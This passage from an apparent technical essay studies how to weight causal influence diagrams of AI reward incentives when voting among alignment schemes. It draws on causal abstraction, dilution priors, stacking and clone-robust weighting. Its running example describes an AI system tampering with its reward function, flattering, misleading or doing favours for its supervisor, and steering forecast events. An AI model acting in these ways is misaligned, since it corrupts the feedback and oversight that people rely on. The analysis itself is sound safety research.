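Splitting a node can also reveal an incentive that a modeller would otherwise overlook. The standard diagram of a reinforcement learning system has one node for the state of the world at each step. The system's actions influence the state, and the state determines the reward, so the system has an incentive to influence the state, as its designers intend. Everitt and colleagues split the state into two nodes, one for the reward function and one for everything else. The new diagram has a path from the action through the reward function to the reward, so the system could gain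 by changing how it is scored.

It is not obvious whether these two diagrams express the same hypothesis, because Everitt and colleagues relate them in two ways. When they introduce the detailed diagram, they say that it removes the assumption that the reward function never changes, which would make the diagrams rivals. Later they treat the reward function as a part of the state that the standard diagram does not show separately, which would make the diagrams two versions of one hypothesis. The standard diagram looks the same either way, so a modeller has to write down what the node "state" contains.

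Two diagrams can be treated as one hypothesis if both simplify to the same diagram, provided the simplification has a limit. The natural limit is to leave unmerged the variables that nobody wants the system to control, which in the running example are the feedback and the forecast events. Without a limit, the rule would treat almost all diagrams as one hypothesis. For example, combining all the chance nodes of H1, H2 and H3 into one node called "world" turns each diagram into answer → world → reward.

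### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction asks more precisely when a simple model is a faithful version of a detailed one. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), Rubenstein and colleagues define an exact transformation. Let X be the variables of the detailed model and Y those of the simple one. A function τ converts each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one, and a second function ω does the same for interventions. The transformation is exact if, for every permitted intervention i,

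P(τ(X) under i) = P(Y under ω(i)).

We get the same probabilities whether we intervene in the detailed model and then simplify it, or simplify it first and then make the corresponding intervention. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) describes this idea as interventions and transformations commuting.

The definition may be too permissive. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives an example in which the transformation remains exact even though the simple model has lost a causal relationship. This can happen because the equation compares only probabilities, so it still holds when equally likely values are rearranged. The equation is also easier to satisfy if the modeller permits few interventions. A missing relationship could be the one that gives a system an incentive, so an exact transformation does not guarantee the same verdicts.

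*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), by Beckers and Halpern, tightens the definition. In a τ-abstraction, τ determines which interventions correspond, so the modeller can no longer choose ω separately. The relation also holds between the causal models themselves and does not depend on a particular probability distribution. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) adopts τ-abstractions because they avoid some of the problems with exact transformations. Beckers and Halpern also define a strong version, in which the simple model must give correct results for every possible intervention, but they concede that this is sometimes too demanding. For a vote among diagrams, a reasonable compromise would be to require correct results only for interventions on the decision and on each variable from the unwanted list.

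Even this can fail if the simple model merges values with different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol. HDL cholesterol lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. Most definitions of abstraction rule out such variables, but Xia and Bareinboim allow them by treating an intervention on the total as a random choice among the detailed interventions it could stand for.

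Another of their examples shows that lumping categories together can add a connection to a graph. Two insurance companies offer three plans, and the company affects the approval of claims only through the plan. Plans 1 and 2 are both cheap, but plan 1 leads to approval 90 per cent of the time and plan 2 only 10 per cent. The first company offers plan 1 with probability 0.4 and plan 2 with probability 0.1, and the second company does the opposite. If we record plans 1 and 2 only as "cheap", the first company's customers with cheap plans have a 74 per cent chance of approval, since (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.74, and the second company's have a 26 per cent chance. The company now seems to matter even among people with the same kind of plan, so the simpler graph needs an extra connection between company and approval. Two modellers with the same hypothesis could therefore draw different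 arrows because one of them used broader categories.

Whether a simplification loses anything important depends on the question. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) gives a method for compressing a variable X into a simpler variable T while keeping as much control as desired over a chosen target Y. The method minimises I(X;T) − β I_c(Y | do(T)), where the first term measures how much detail T keeps about X, the second measures how much intervening on T reduces uncertainty about Y, and β sets the balance between them. The paper also defines when two compressed variables are equivalent. A hand-drawn diagram does not contain the probabilities the method needs, but a modeller can still choose the target before simplifying.

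### Are some variables better than others?

Philosophers of science have asked whether the modeller's choice of variables is partly a matter of taste, as it has seemed so far. James Woodward argues that some variables serve causal reasoning better than others, for instance because we can intervene on them separately and with unambiguous effects. Total cholesterol does badly by this standard. Peter Spirtes points out, however, that two sets of variables can carry the same information and still have different causal graphs.

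A user's opinion before reading some posts influences their opinion afterward, so a diagram of these two variables has an arrow between them. We could instead use the initial opinion and the size of the change as the variables. If the change does not depend on the initial opinion, this second diagram has no arrow. Each description lets us calculate the other, but we cannot turn one diagram into the other by deleting or merging variables.

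Rubenstein and colleagues write that there is no such thing as a "correct" model, and they offer no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations. But a modeller who wants to find unwanted incentives cannot choose variables arbitrarily. Engineers can protect a reward function without protecting the rest of the world, so merging the two into one variable hides a distinction that people could act on. It matters much less whether the diagram includes the news report that makes an outcome known. The choice seems largely conventional for variables like the news report, and much less so for those on the unwanted list.

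### Same verdicts or same ranking

A modeller could avoid these difficulties by comparing only the results of the path test. Two diagrams would then count as one hypothesis if they show the same unwanted incentives for every scheme. This rule merges the four drawings of H1 but keeps H2 and H3 apart, since reward modelling (R) has one unwanted incentive under H2 and two under H3.

But different causal mechanisms can produce the same verdicts. In a variant of H2, called H2′, the system does favours for the supervisor instead of changing the supervisor's beliefs, so the supervisor knows that the answers are poor but rates them highly anyway. Under both hypotheses, R has an unwanted incentive on the feedback, and C and O have none. They are still different claims about the world, because giving the supervisor better ways to check facts would help under H2 but not under H2′, and evidence that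 supervisors are easy to fool would support only H2.

If the two hypotheses vote separately, C wins under plurality with two of the four first places, but if they share one vote, the result is again a three-way tie. Merging them would do no harm if the merged hypothesis kept their combined weight, but a rule of one vote per hypothesis gives it only one vote.

The verdicts also depend on which schemes are on the ballot. Suppose someone adds a version of reward modelling in which the supervisor is anonymous and cannot receive favours. This scheme has an unwanted incentive under H2 but none under H2′, so adding it would make the test count the two diagrams as two voters instead of one.

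Merging by final ranking is the same as deleting repeated rankings before the count. It loses even more, because unrelated hypotheses that agree get only one vote between them. Suppose five such hypotheses lead to C > O > R and one leads to O > C > R, and all six are equally plausible. Merging by ranking leaves one vote for each ranking, although hypotheses that rank C first hold five sixths of the probability.

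It also merges hypotheses with different verdicts. Under H1, all three schemes pass the path test because none has an unwanted incentive, and the modeller, who breaks ties by usefulness, ranks them R > C > O. A hypothesis under which C and O each have one unwanted incentive and R has none would give the same ranking, but only R would pass. If the modeller decided that C was more useful than R, H1 would give C > R > O, while the other hypothesis would still give R > C > O. Whether the two hypotheses counted as one would therefore depend on an opinion about usefulness.

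Computer scientists who simplify decision problems face a similar choice between outcomes and reasons. Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, use the example of an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger without running out of battery. Even on a three-by-three grid, their model has 93 states. Their method takes a property, such as running out of battery, and finds the smallest sets of conditions that are enough to cause or prevent it. It then merges states that have or lack the property for the same reasons. On several standard test problems, the simplified models were small and still led to nearly optimal decisions. A modeller could likewise merge causal diagrams only if they give the same verdicts for the same reasons. However, Schmidt and colleagues have to analyse the whole decision process before they can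 simplify it, and they do not expect any automated method to work for every problem.

### A procedure

None of the five tests is good enough alone, but a modeller can combine their useful parts. The following procedure relies mainly on deletion and on the idea that different hypotheses should predict different results for some experiment.

1. Before looking at any rankings, agree on a list of variables that the system should not control. Write down what every variable in every diagram covers, and translate different labels for the same thing.
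2. In each diagram, delete every variable that has at most one child, unless it is the decision, a utility, something the system observes or a variable on the list. The order of deletion makes no difference, because deleting one variable never gives another more children. Do not merge variables on the list with anything else.
3. Compare the reduced diagrams. If they differ, look for an experiment that could show which is right. If there is one, the diagrams express different hypotheses, even if they are Markov equivalent. If there is none, the difference is probably a matter of drawing.
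4. If the reduced diagrams are the same, check whether the originals make conflicting predictions about any deleted variable. If they do, keep them apart. Otherwise treat them as one hypothesis.
5. Run the path test on all the diagrams of each hypothesis. If their verdicts differ, there is a mistake in one of the earlier steps.

The four drawings of H1 pass through step 4 and become one hypothesis. H2 and H3 differ at step 3, because only H3 has an arrow from the answer to the forecast events. One could test for that arrow by randomly choosing which answers to publish and which to withhold, then comparing what happens. The proposal to give H2 and H3 half a vote each therefore fails, and C wins as it did in the original count.

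Step 4 handles pairs such as H2 and H2′. If we delete the supervisor's beliefs from one and the favours from the other, both diagrams contain the same path from the answer through the feedback to the reward. But if we hold the supervisor's beliefs fixed, the answer still affects the feedback under H2′ and no longer does under H2, so the two diagrams should keep separate votes.

The procedure takes every missing arrow to mean that there is no influence, but modellers often leave out weak influences to keep a diagram readable. The only remedy is to ask whoever drew it. The procedure also doesn't cover some modelling choices. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that when earlier AI systems help to train a later one, a modeller can draw them as agents with their own decisions or as part of the process that generates the feedback. Deleting variables does not turn one drawing into the other.

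A yes-or-no answer is also awkward for diagrams that are nearly the same. Diagram A may differ from B by one very weak arrow, and B from C by another. If we treat each of these pairs as one hypothesis, we must treat A and C as one too, and a long chain of such steps can force us to equate diagrams that are quite different. A graded measure of similarity would suit such cases better.

Finally, asking for an experiment makes it harder to invent extra voters, but it does not stop someone from splitting a hypothesis into parts that really differ. A supporter of R could split H1 into one version in which supervisors form their judgement within a minute and another in which they take longer. Timing the supervisors could distinguish the two, so the procedure accepts them as separate hypotheses. With one vote each, they would give R two of the four first places. But together they are exactly as plausible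 as H1, so one vote each gives them too much weight.

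## Giving hypotheses unequal plausibility

Giving each hypothesis one vote can be wrong even if nobody splits a hypothesis, because it treats H1, H2 and H3 as equally likely. A modeller may have good reasons to think they aren't. For example, most forecasts probably have few readers, which counts against H3.

Giving each diagram one vote also assigns probabilities to the hypotheses, and these depend on how people draw the diagrams. If H1 has k optional variables, and so 2ᵏ diagrams, while the other two hypotheses have one diagram each, H1's share of the vote is 2ᵏ/(2ᵏ + 2).

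| Optional variables in H1 (k) | Diagrams of H1 | Share of H1 | Share of H2 and of H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 each |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 each |
| 2 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 each |
| 3 | 8 | 4/5 | 1/10 each |

In the first row, the modeller acts as though there were a 33 per cent chance that the system cannot influence the supervisor's feedback. By the last row, that chance has risen to 80 per cent, although the modeller has learned nothing new about supervisors.

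### Probabilities first, diagrams second

The remedy is to assign probabilities to the hypotheses first, then divide each hypothesis's probability among its diagrams. It doesn't matter how the modeller divides it, as long as all the diagrams of a hypothesis give the same ranking.

Suppose the modeller gives H1 a probability of 0.40, H2 0.35 and H3 0.25. These numbers are invented, like the rankings. Each hypothesis's vote now has a weight equal to its probability.

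| Scheme | First places | Borda points | Head-to-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.40 | 0.80 | loses to C and to O, 0.40–0.60 each |
| C | 0.35 | 1.35 | beats R 0.60–0.40, beats O 0.75–0.25 |
| O | 0.25 | 0.85 | beats R 0.60–0.40, loses to C 0.25–0.75 |

C is still the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. Plurality now elects R instead of producing a tie, even though R has a 60 per cent chance of being the worst of the three schemes. With these weights, a scheme's Borda score is the expected number of rivals it outranks, which is 1.35 out of 2 for C.

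If someone draws H1 in four versions, each version gets 0.10. R still has 0.40 of the first places, and no other number in the table changes.

These weights also work with voting rules that accept only whole ballots. An electorate of 20 with 8 ballots for H1, 7 for H2 and 5 for H3 has the same proportions, and the result of a homogeneous rule depends only on the proportions.

### Dilution priors

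Statisticians face the same problem when they are unsure which model to use. They often start from a uniform prior, which gives every candidate model the same probability before they look at the data. *Dilution Priors* (George, 2010) develops an alternative that George had proposed in 1999. A dilution prior spreads probability evenly over groups of similar models, and each group's share is then divided among its members.

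George's main example is a regression, a formula that predicts an outcome from a set of variables. The first variable, X₁, is unrelated to the others, and X₂ to Xₚ are so alike that any of them can stand in for the rest. Each variable can be in or out, so there are 2ᵖ models, but they fall into only four distinct groups: no variables, X₁ alone, one or more of the lookalikes, and X₁ with one or more of the lookalikes. George would give each group a probability of 1/4.

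With five variables, a uniform prior instead gives 1/32 to "nothing", 1/32 to "X₁ alone" and 15/32 to each of the other two cases. Each additional lookalike halves the probability of "X₁ alone", which is a serious problem if X₁ is the only variable that matters.

Dilution also lowers the weight of each diagram when a hypothesis is drawn more than once. When H1 has one diagram, that diagram has a weight of 0.40, more than the 0.35 for H2's diagram. After three more drawings of H1, each has only 0.10. George advises against using dilution priors to compare two individual models, because their relative strength should not depend on what else is on the list. This does no harm in the vote, where only the total for each hypothesis counts, but the 0.10 is not a judgement on a single diagram.

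George suggests three ways to construct a dilution prior:

- The first generates random imaginary data many times and records which model of a given size fits best. A model's probability is proportional to how often it wins. Similar models compete for the same wins, so each gets fewer. The method is slow because it has to consider every possible model.
- The second penalises models whose own variables overlap. The penalty is based on the determinant of their correlation matrix, which is 1 if the variables are uncorrelated and 0 if one is redundant. For two variables with correlation r it equals 1 − r², so in the simplest version a correlation of 0.9 leaves a model with 19 per cent of its original weight.
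- The third gives more weight to models that are further away from the others, and it works for any models between which we can measure a distance.

The second method is quick, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a variable has k exact copies. The penalty removes every model that contains two or more of them, but k models with a single copy remain for each model with none. If all models started with equal weight, the variable is now included with probability k/(k + 1), which still rises with k. George acknowledges that the method overlooks similar models that use different variables.

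The first method has a different weakness when applied to causal diagrams, because it measures similarity by fit to data. Markov equivalent diagrams would therefore split the weight of a single hypothesis even if they implied different incentives. A distance based on predicted data has the same weakness.

With only a few hypotheses, it is easier to copy another of George's examples. A tree model makes predictions from the answers to a series of questions, such as whether a person's income is above a certain amount. Chipman, George and McCulloch generate trees at random by choosing a variable for each question and then a cut-off, so a variable with a thousand possible cut-offs is no more likely to appear than one with two. In the same way, choosing a hypothesis first and then one of its drawings gives no advantage to hypotheses with more drawings.

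### Can evidence correct a bad prior?

A poor choice of starting weights can take a lot of evidence to overcome. Barbieri, Berger and colleagues (2018) study an example in *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables*. A regression has several unrelated variables and k exact copies of one more variable, x. For any choice of the other variables, 2ᵏ − 1 models contain at least one copy of x and only one contains none. If all models are equally likely at the start, the prior probability that x belongs in the model is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 97 per cent with five copies.

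Let m be the factor by which the data favour models with x over models without it. This factor does not depend on the number of copies. After seeing the data, the probability of x is

(2ᵏ − 1)m / (1 + (2ᵏ − 1)m).

Suppose the data count against x by ten to one, so m = 0.1. With a single copy, the probability of x falls from 50 to 9 per cent. With five copies, it falls only from 97 to 76 per cent, so the analysis still favours including x despite the evidence against it.

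One common prior reduces the problem without removing it. It gives equal probability to each possible number of variables, then divides each size's probability equally among the models of that size. With ten other variables, two of which are in the model, and five copies of x, the paper's formula gives prior odds of about 2.4 to 1 for including x, compared with 31 to 1 if all models are equally likely. Giving equal weight to each size of causal diagram would probably also reduce the problem without removing it.

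Barbieri and colleagues fully correct for the duplication in this example by giving each of the k copies of x an inclusion probability of 1 − (1 − θ)^(1/k), where θ is the inclusion probability of an ordinary variable. For θ = 0.5 and five copies, each copy gets about 0.13, and the probability that at least one copy is included is again 0.5. They add that it is much less clear what to do about other patterns of correlation.

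The correction can also cause trouble if someone later judges the copies one at a time. A popular way to choose a single model is to keep every variable whose probability is at least one half. Even if x very probably matters, its copies may all fall below that threshold. Similarly, a modeller who discards all diagrams with a weight below 0.15 would delete the four drawings of H1, at 0.10 each, and keep H2 and H3, although H1 is the most plausible hypothesis. Any such threshold should apply to the total weight of each hypothesis.

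### Priors over theories in economics

Economists have used dilution priors to study why some countries grow faster than others. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (Steel, 2019) lists geography, trade and institutions as the three traditional types of explanation. Each may be measured in several ways, so a theory with many measures can appear in far more models than its rivals.

Steel reports that Durlauf, Kourtellos and Tan (2008) dealt with this in *Are Any Growth Theories Robust?* by making their prior uniform over theories instead of models, with a correction for overlapping variables. They found little evidence that "fundamental" theories of growth explain much, but strong evidence that macroeconomic policy matters and that regions differ in ways the theories do not explain.

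A dispute about sub-Saharan Africa suggests how much the prior can matter. Masanjala and Papageorgiou asked whether growth there has different causes than elsewhere. Their models included interaction terms, which allow a factor such as education to have a different effect in African countries. Crespo Cuaresma objected that their uniform prior allowed models with an interaction term but without the separate effects of the factors it combines, and reported that excluding such models led to different conclusions.

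In *Model Priors Revisited*, Moser and Hofmarcher (2014) compared several priors on the same data, including the uniform prior, one that excludes the disputed models, and a dilution prior built from George's random imaginary data. The priors led to similarly good predictions, but Steel notes large differences in the probability that particular variables belonged in the model. In *Macroeconomic Applications of Bayesian Model Averaging*, Moser (2015) likewise summarises the work as showing that the stricter priors changed which models ranked highest but had little effect on predictive performance.

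This means that a modeller could weight the causal diagrams badly and still predict well, so good predictions don't show that the weights are well chosen. The vote depends on which variables influence which others, and that is closer to the part of the results that changed.

### Model averaging and stacking

The growth studies use Bayesian model averaging. It multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the observed data under that model, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and uses them as weights for averaging the models' predictions. We can update the weights of causal hypotheses in the same way. Suppose the experiment of publishing some answers and withholding others gives a result four times as likely under H3 as under H1 or H2. The weights change from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.23, 0.20 and 0.57, and O now wins under plurality, Borda and head-to-head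 comparison.

Model averaging is vulnerable to duplicate diagrams because each copy adds to its hypothesis's prior weight. Suppose all diagrams start with equal weight. If each hypothesis has one diagram, the same experiment raises H3 to two thirds, and O wins. If H1 has four diagrams instead, H1 and H3 both end up with 4/9 and H2 with 1/9. C then beats each of the others by 5/9 to 4/9, so the three redundant diagrams have cancelled the effect of the experiment.

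Removing poor models does not solve the problem of duplicates, because a copy of a good model explains the data as well as the original does. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (FitzGerald, Hämmerer and colleagues, 2019) uses "model dilution" to mean that even the best model loses probability as the list of models grows. George uses "dilution" for the cure rather than the problem. The paper's method also considers shorter lists and favours the lists that explain the data best, which in effect drops models that explain it badly.

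Stacking is an alternative that copies do not affect. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, describes a version that chooses the weights w₁, …, w_K to maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ pₖ(yᵢ).

Here pₖ(yᵢ) is the probability that model k gives to outcome yᵢ when fitted to all the other outcomes. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Stacking therefore picks the combination of models that predicts best, regardless of how probable each model is.

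Suppose model A gave a probability of 0.8 to what actually happened in half of the cases and 0.2 in the other half, and model B did the opposite. If the two models start out equally probable, model averaging and stacking both give them equal weight, and the combined forecast gives every outcome a probability of 0.5. Now suppose the list contains four copies of A and one of B. Model averaging gives A a total weight of 0.8, so the combined forecast gives the outcomes a probability of 0.68 in half of the cases and 0.32 in the other half, which scores worse. Stacking still gives A a total weight of 0.5, because the copies make identical predictions and only the sum of their weights affects the score.

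Yao considers stacking the only method he discusses with this immunity to duplicates, and warns that model averaging can perform disastrously when there are many similar weak models. Stacking also makes fewer assumptions. Model averaging works best if one of the models is true. If none is, with enough data it usually puts all its weight on the model closest to the truth, even if others are nearly as good. Causal influence diagrams are always simplifications, so this seems to favour stacking.

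However, stacking requires observed outcomes, and there may be none for an alignment scheme that nobody has used. Tests on today's systems could help, but they may not show whether a more capable system could influence its supervisor. The publishing experiment could provide data on one arrow of H3, but it would provide little evidence about the arrows that distinguish H1 from H2.

More observational data would not always be enough either, because stacking determines only the combined weight of diagrams that make identical predictions, as Markov equivalent diagrams can. How that weight is divided among them may decide the vote.

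For now, we have to set the weights mostly by judgement and update them with Bayes' rule when an experiment gives evidence about one of the hypotheses.

### Can't we split hypotheses too?

A critic could object that assigning probabilities to hypotheses only moves the problem from diagrams to hypotheses. We can divide hypotheses as freely as we can redraw diagrams, so why should three be the right number?

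The first reply is that the number of hypotheses doesn't matter if the probabilities are coherent. If someone splits H1 by how quickly supervisors form their judgement, the two parts might have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.15, or 0.10 and 0.30, but they must add up to 0.40. R therefore gets the same total support as before. Splitting changes the result only if each part receives a fixed share.

This reply assumes that the modeller has an opinion about H1. A modeller with no idea might want to treat all possibilities alike, and then it matters how they are divided. Suppose we ask first whether the system can influence the feedback and then, if it can, whether its answers also change the events they forecast. If we give each answer an even chance, H1 gets 1/2 and H2 and H3 get 1/4 each. If we ask about the forecast events first, H3 gets 1/2 and H1 and H2 get 1/4 each. C ties with R head-to-head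 in the first case and with O in the second, but beats both if each hypothesis gets 1/3. The critic is right that none of these three divisions is obviously the neutral one, so a modeller without relevant evidence can't get a trustworthy winner from the vote.

Even people who do have opinions are influenced by how the possibilities are listed, an effect psychologists call partition dependence. When people distribute probability over a list, they tend towards equal shares, so a possibility gets more in total if the list divides it into several items.

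Suppose a modeller's true probabilities for H1, H2 and H3 are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, but the stated ones lie a quarter of the way (an invented figure) towards equal shares for every entry on the list. If the list contains only H1, H2 and H3, H1 gets 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.38. If it contains four versions of H1 alongside H2 and H3, the four together get 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 4/6 ≈ 0.47. C still beats R, but by 0.53 to 0.47 instead of 0.62 to 0.38. With a somewhat stronger effect, R would win, and the duplicate diagrams would have changed the result by influencing the modeller's judgement.

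It therefore makes sense to ask people for the probabilities of the broad hypotheses before showing them the individual diagrams. One could also give different people different lists, or ask the same person about H1 as a whole and later about its parts. If the probabilities of the parts add up to much more than the probability of the whole, at least one of the answers needs revising.

A longer list can sometimes help, though, by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten. Suppose a system could influence its supervisor by flattery, false information or favours, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, so a modeller who had thought only of flattery should lower the probability of H1 after seeing the full list. But if the three items were just different descriptions of flattery, the chance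 would still be 20 per cent.

Barbieri and colleagues make a similar distinction about genes whose measurements are almost identical. The large prior probability for a group of k such genes is correct if we believe that each gene has its own even chance of mattering, but not if we believe only that the group as a whole has an even chance. For causal hypotheses, it helps to imagine that an experiment has ruled out one on the list. If the others then become impossible too, they were the same idea in different words. If their probabilities barely change, they are separate possibilities and can reasonably add to the total.

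## Discounting near-duplicate diagrams by distance

To assign probabilities to hypotheses, we need to know where one hypothesis ends and the next begins. The earlier chain of diagrams A, B and C has no such border, since each diagram differs from the next by one weak arrow. We could measure how far apart the diagrams are and make close ones share part of their weight, instead of merging all three or giving each a full vote. This requires choosing a distance measure and a rule that turns distances into weights.

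### Four ways to measure distance

The simplest distance counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, show its main weakness with a graph of five variables, in which X₁ influences X₂ and both influence three outcomes. Adding an arrow between two outcomes and reversing the arrow from X₁ to X₂ each count as one difference, but the reversal makes far more of the graph's predictions wrong.

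Their alternative, the structural intervention distance, assumes that the first graph is true and counts the ordered pairs of variables (i, j) for which the second graph gives a wrong formula for the effect of setting i on j. The formula adjusts for the variables that point to i, meaning that it compares only cases where those variables have the same values. The extra arrow between outcomes makes us adjust for one unnecessary variable, which is harmless here, so the distance is 0. The reversed arrow makes us ignore a common cause, and the distance is 8 out of a possible 20.

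This tolerance of extra arrows is a problem when we compare diagrams by the incentives they show. Peters and Bühlmann prove that the distance from one graph to another is zero exactly when the second contains every arrow of the first. Suppose we draw our three hypotheses with the same variables and treat the decision as an ordinary variable. H2 adds to H1 an arrow from the answer to the supervisor's beliefs, and H3 adds to H2 an arrow from the answer to the forecast events. The distance from H1 to H2 or H3 is then 0, even though the added arrows create the unwanted incentives. The distance from H2 or H3 to H1 is positive.

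Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025) show in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets* that a symmetrised version, which adds up the two directions, still breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. They instead order graphs by whether one model is a special case of another, and define distance as the number of steps between neighbouring graphs on the shortest route. For graphs that represent a whole Markov equivalence class, this distance can differ greatly from a count of arrows. In one of their examples with n + 1 variables, two graphs are a single step apart but differ in n + 1 edges. For fully directed causal graphs, however, their distance coincides with a version of the simple count, so counting arrows is easier to defend for causal diagrams than the five-variable example suggests.

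A modeller could also measure the distance between two diagrams by comparing their results instead of their arrows. One such distance is the number of combinations of scheme and variable for which the diagrams give different verdicts on unwanted incentives. Another is Kendall's distance, which counts the pairs of schemes that the two diagrams rank in opposite order.

| Pair | Arrows that differ | Verdicts that differ | Pairs of schemes in opposite order |
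|---|---|---|---|
| H1 and H2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| H1 and H3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| H2 and H3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

H1 and H2 are the closest pair when distance is measured by verdicts, but H2 and H3 are closest when it is measured by rankings. The ranking distance is the worst choice for a vote because, like deleting repeated rankings, it makes unrelated hypotheses that agree share a single vote. The verdict distance has a milder form of the same fault, since it puts H2 at distance 0 from H2′, the variant in which the system does favours for the supervisor. Counting arrows separates H2 from H2′, but it gives the arrow that distinguishes H1 from H2 no more weight than a harmless one.

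It works better to combine the two counts, for example by defining the distance as half the number of differing arrows plus twice the number of differing verdicts (the factors are invented). Both terms are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality, so their sum has both properties. H1 and H2 are then 2.5 apart, H2 and H3 are 4.5 apart, and H1 and H3 are 7 apart. The arrow count only makes sense for diagrams with the same variables, so the modeller should first delete the optional variables, as in the procedure for merging diagrams.

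### What the weights should satisfy

In their work on benchmarks, Berriaud and Wattenhofer assume that someone has already chosen a distance and ask how to turn it into weights that add up to 1. They set five main conditions, which in terms of diagrams are:

- Positivity: every diagram gets some weight.
- Symmetry: if we can swap diagrams around without changing any distance, the swapped diagrams have equal weights. Exact copies therefore get the same weight.
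- Fairness among near-clones: diagrams that are almost identical get almost the same weight.
- Continuity: moving every diagram slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy of a diagram has almost no effect on the weights of diagrams further from it than some distance α.

They considered a stronger form of continuity, under which a group of near-clones would together have about the same weight as a single diagram in their place. A vote among diagrams seems to need this property, but it conflicts with fairness.

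The example starts with two points, X and Y, which by symmetry get ½ each. If we replace Y with two points very close together, at equal distances from X, the stronger condition keeps their total near ½, so each gets about ¼. If we then replace one of these with a pair much closer together still, the new points get about ⅛ each, while the third keeps ¼. All three lie in almost the same place, yet one has twice the weight of each of the others. If they had instead formed a tiny equilateral triangle, symmetry would have given each ⅙. So the weights depend on the shape of the triangle even when its size is negligible.

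Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness and give up the stronger condition, partly because someone could otherwise design near-copies that take weight from the original. In a vote among diagrams, it is often reasonable to keep the stronger condition and give up fairness instead, because if all versions of H1 rank the schemes alike, only their total weight matters.

Fairness matters when near-copies disagree. In an earlier example, adding one variable to a version of H1 changed its ranking from R > C > O to R > O > C. Someone who draws more copies of one version can then increase its weight at the other's expense. Locality does not prevent this because it protects only distant diagrams.

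### Dividing up the space

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) develops distance-based weights for training AI systems on human feedback. The weights are meant for near-identical answers, which are candidates rather than voters, but they could also be applied to diagrams. In a small test, the language model gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard training method, adding near-copies of some answers changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art. With the new weights, the scores hardly changed.

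An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer on the list. This region is called a Voronoi cell. In their example, the space is a unit square and the answers are three of its corners: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-copy of the third answer at (0.9, 1), the two together get 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone.

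Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to how the pair divides this weight. The original gets 0.025 and the near-copy 0.395, because the near-copy lies between the original and most of the square. If the near-copy moved onto the original, the two would split their cell equally and get about 0.19 each, so the weights jump at that point. The weights also depend on where the space ends, which is probably the more serious problem for causal diagrams because the set of all possible diagrams has no natural boundary.

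Berriaud and Wattenhofer's own method replaces the cells with balls of a fixed radius r. It assigns one vote to each point of the space that lies within r of at least one element, and splits that vote equally among all the elements within r of that point.

The method handles the chain from A to C well, because adding B reduces only the weights of A and C, the two diagrams it resembles. Suppose the diagrams lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 2 and an unrelated diagram D far away, and let r be 1. Without B, the other three diagrams have intervals of length 2 that don't overlap, so each gets a weight of ⅓. B's interval overlaps half of A's and half of C's, so adding B lowers A and C to ¼ each and gives B ⅙, while D keeps its ⅓.

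Berriaud and colleagues later defined a sharing coefficient that measures how much weight two elements share under this method. B shares all of its weight, 1/12 with A and 1/12 with C. This could help explain to the person who drew B why it counts for so little.

The method needs coordinates and straight-line distances, but for causal diagrams we usually have only a table of pairwise distances. Even in a plane, the method breaks the symmetry condition if we measure distance by adding the horizontal and vertical differences.

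### Linking diagrams at many thresholds

Berriaud and colleagues' newer method needs only such a table. In its simplest version, it has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold r and link any two diagrams whose distance is at most r.
2. Put diagrams in the same class if they have exactly the same links, counting each diagram as linked to itself.
3. Give every class an equal share of the weight and divide it equally among the diagrams in the class.
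4. Do this for every r from 0 to an upper limit α, and average the results.

Averaging over thresholds removes the need for a sharp border, because a small change in one distance affects the links at only a few thresholds. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, so the structural intervention distance is unsuitable. The inequality ensures that two almost identical diagrams are almost equally far from any third diagram, and therefore have the same links at nearly every threshold.

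For the running example, suppose H1 has four versions, each with one harmless arrow that the other three lack. Any two versions then differ in two arrows, so their mixed distance is 1. All other distances are above 2. Let r range from 0 to 2, with equal weight on every value.

| Threshold r | Classes | H1 in total | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | six, one for each diagram | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
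| 1 to 2 | three, one for each hypothesis | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

R and C now tie head-to-head at 0.50 each. R wins under plurality, and C wins the Borda count with 1.25 points to 1.00 for R and 0.75 for O. Without any discount, R would win under all three methods.

Now suppose a differing arrow adds 0.1 to the distance instead of 0.5. The four versions are then 0.2 apart and form a single class at nine tenths of the thresholds. H1 gets 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3 ≈ 0.367, H2 and H3 get about 0.317 each, and C beats R by 0.633 to 0.367. Whether C wins outright or ties therefore depends on how much a harmless arrow adds to the distance, which the method does not specify.

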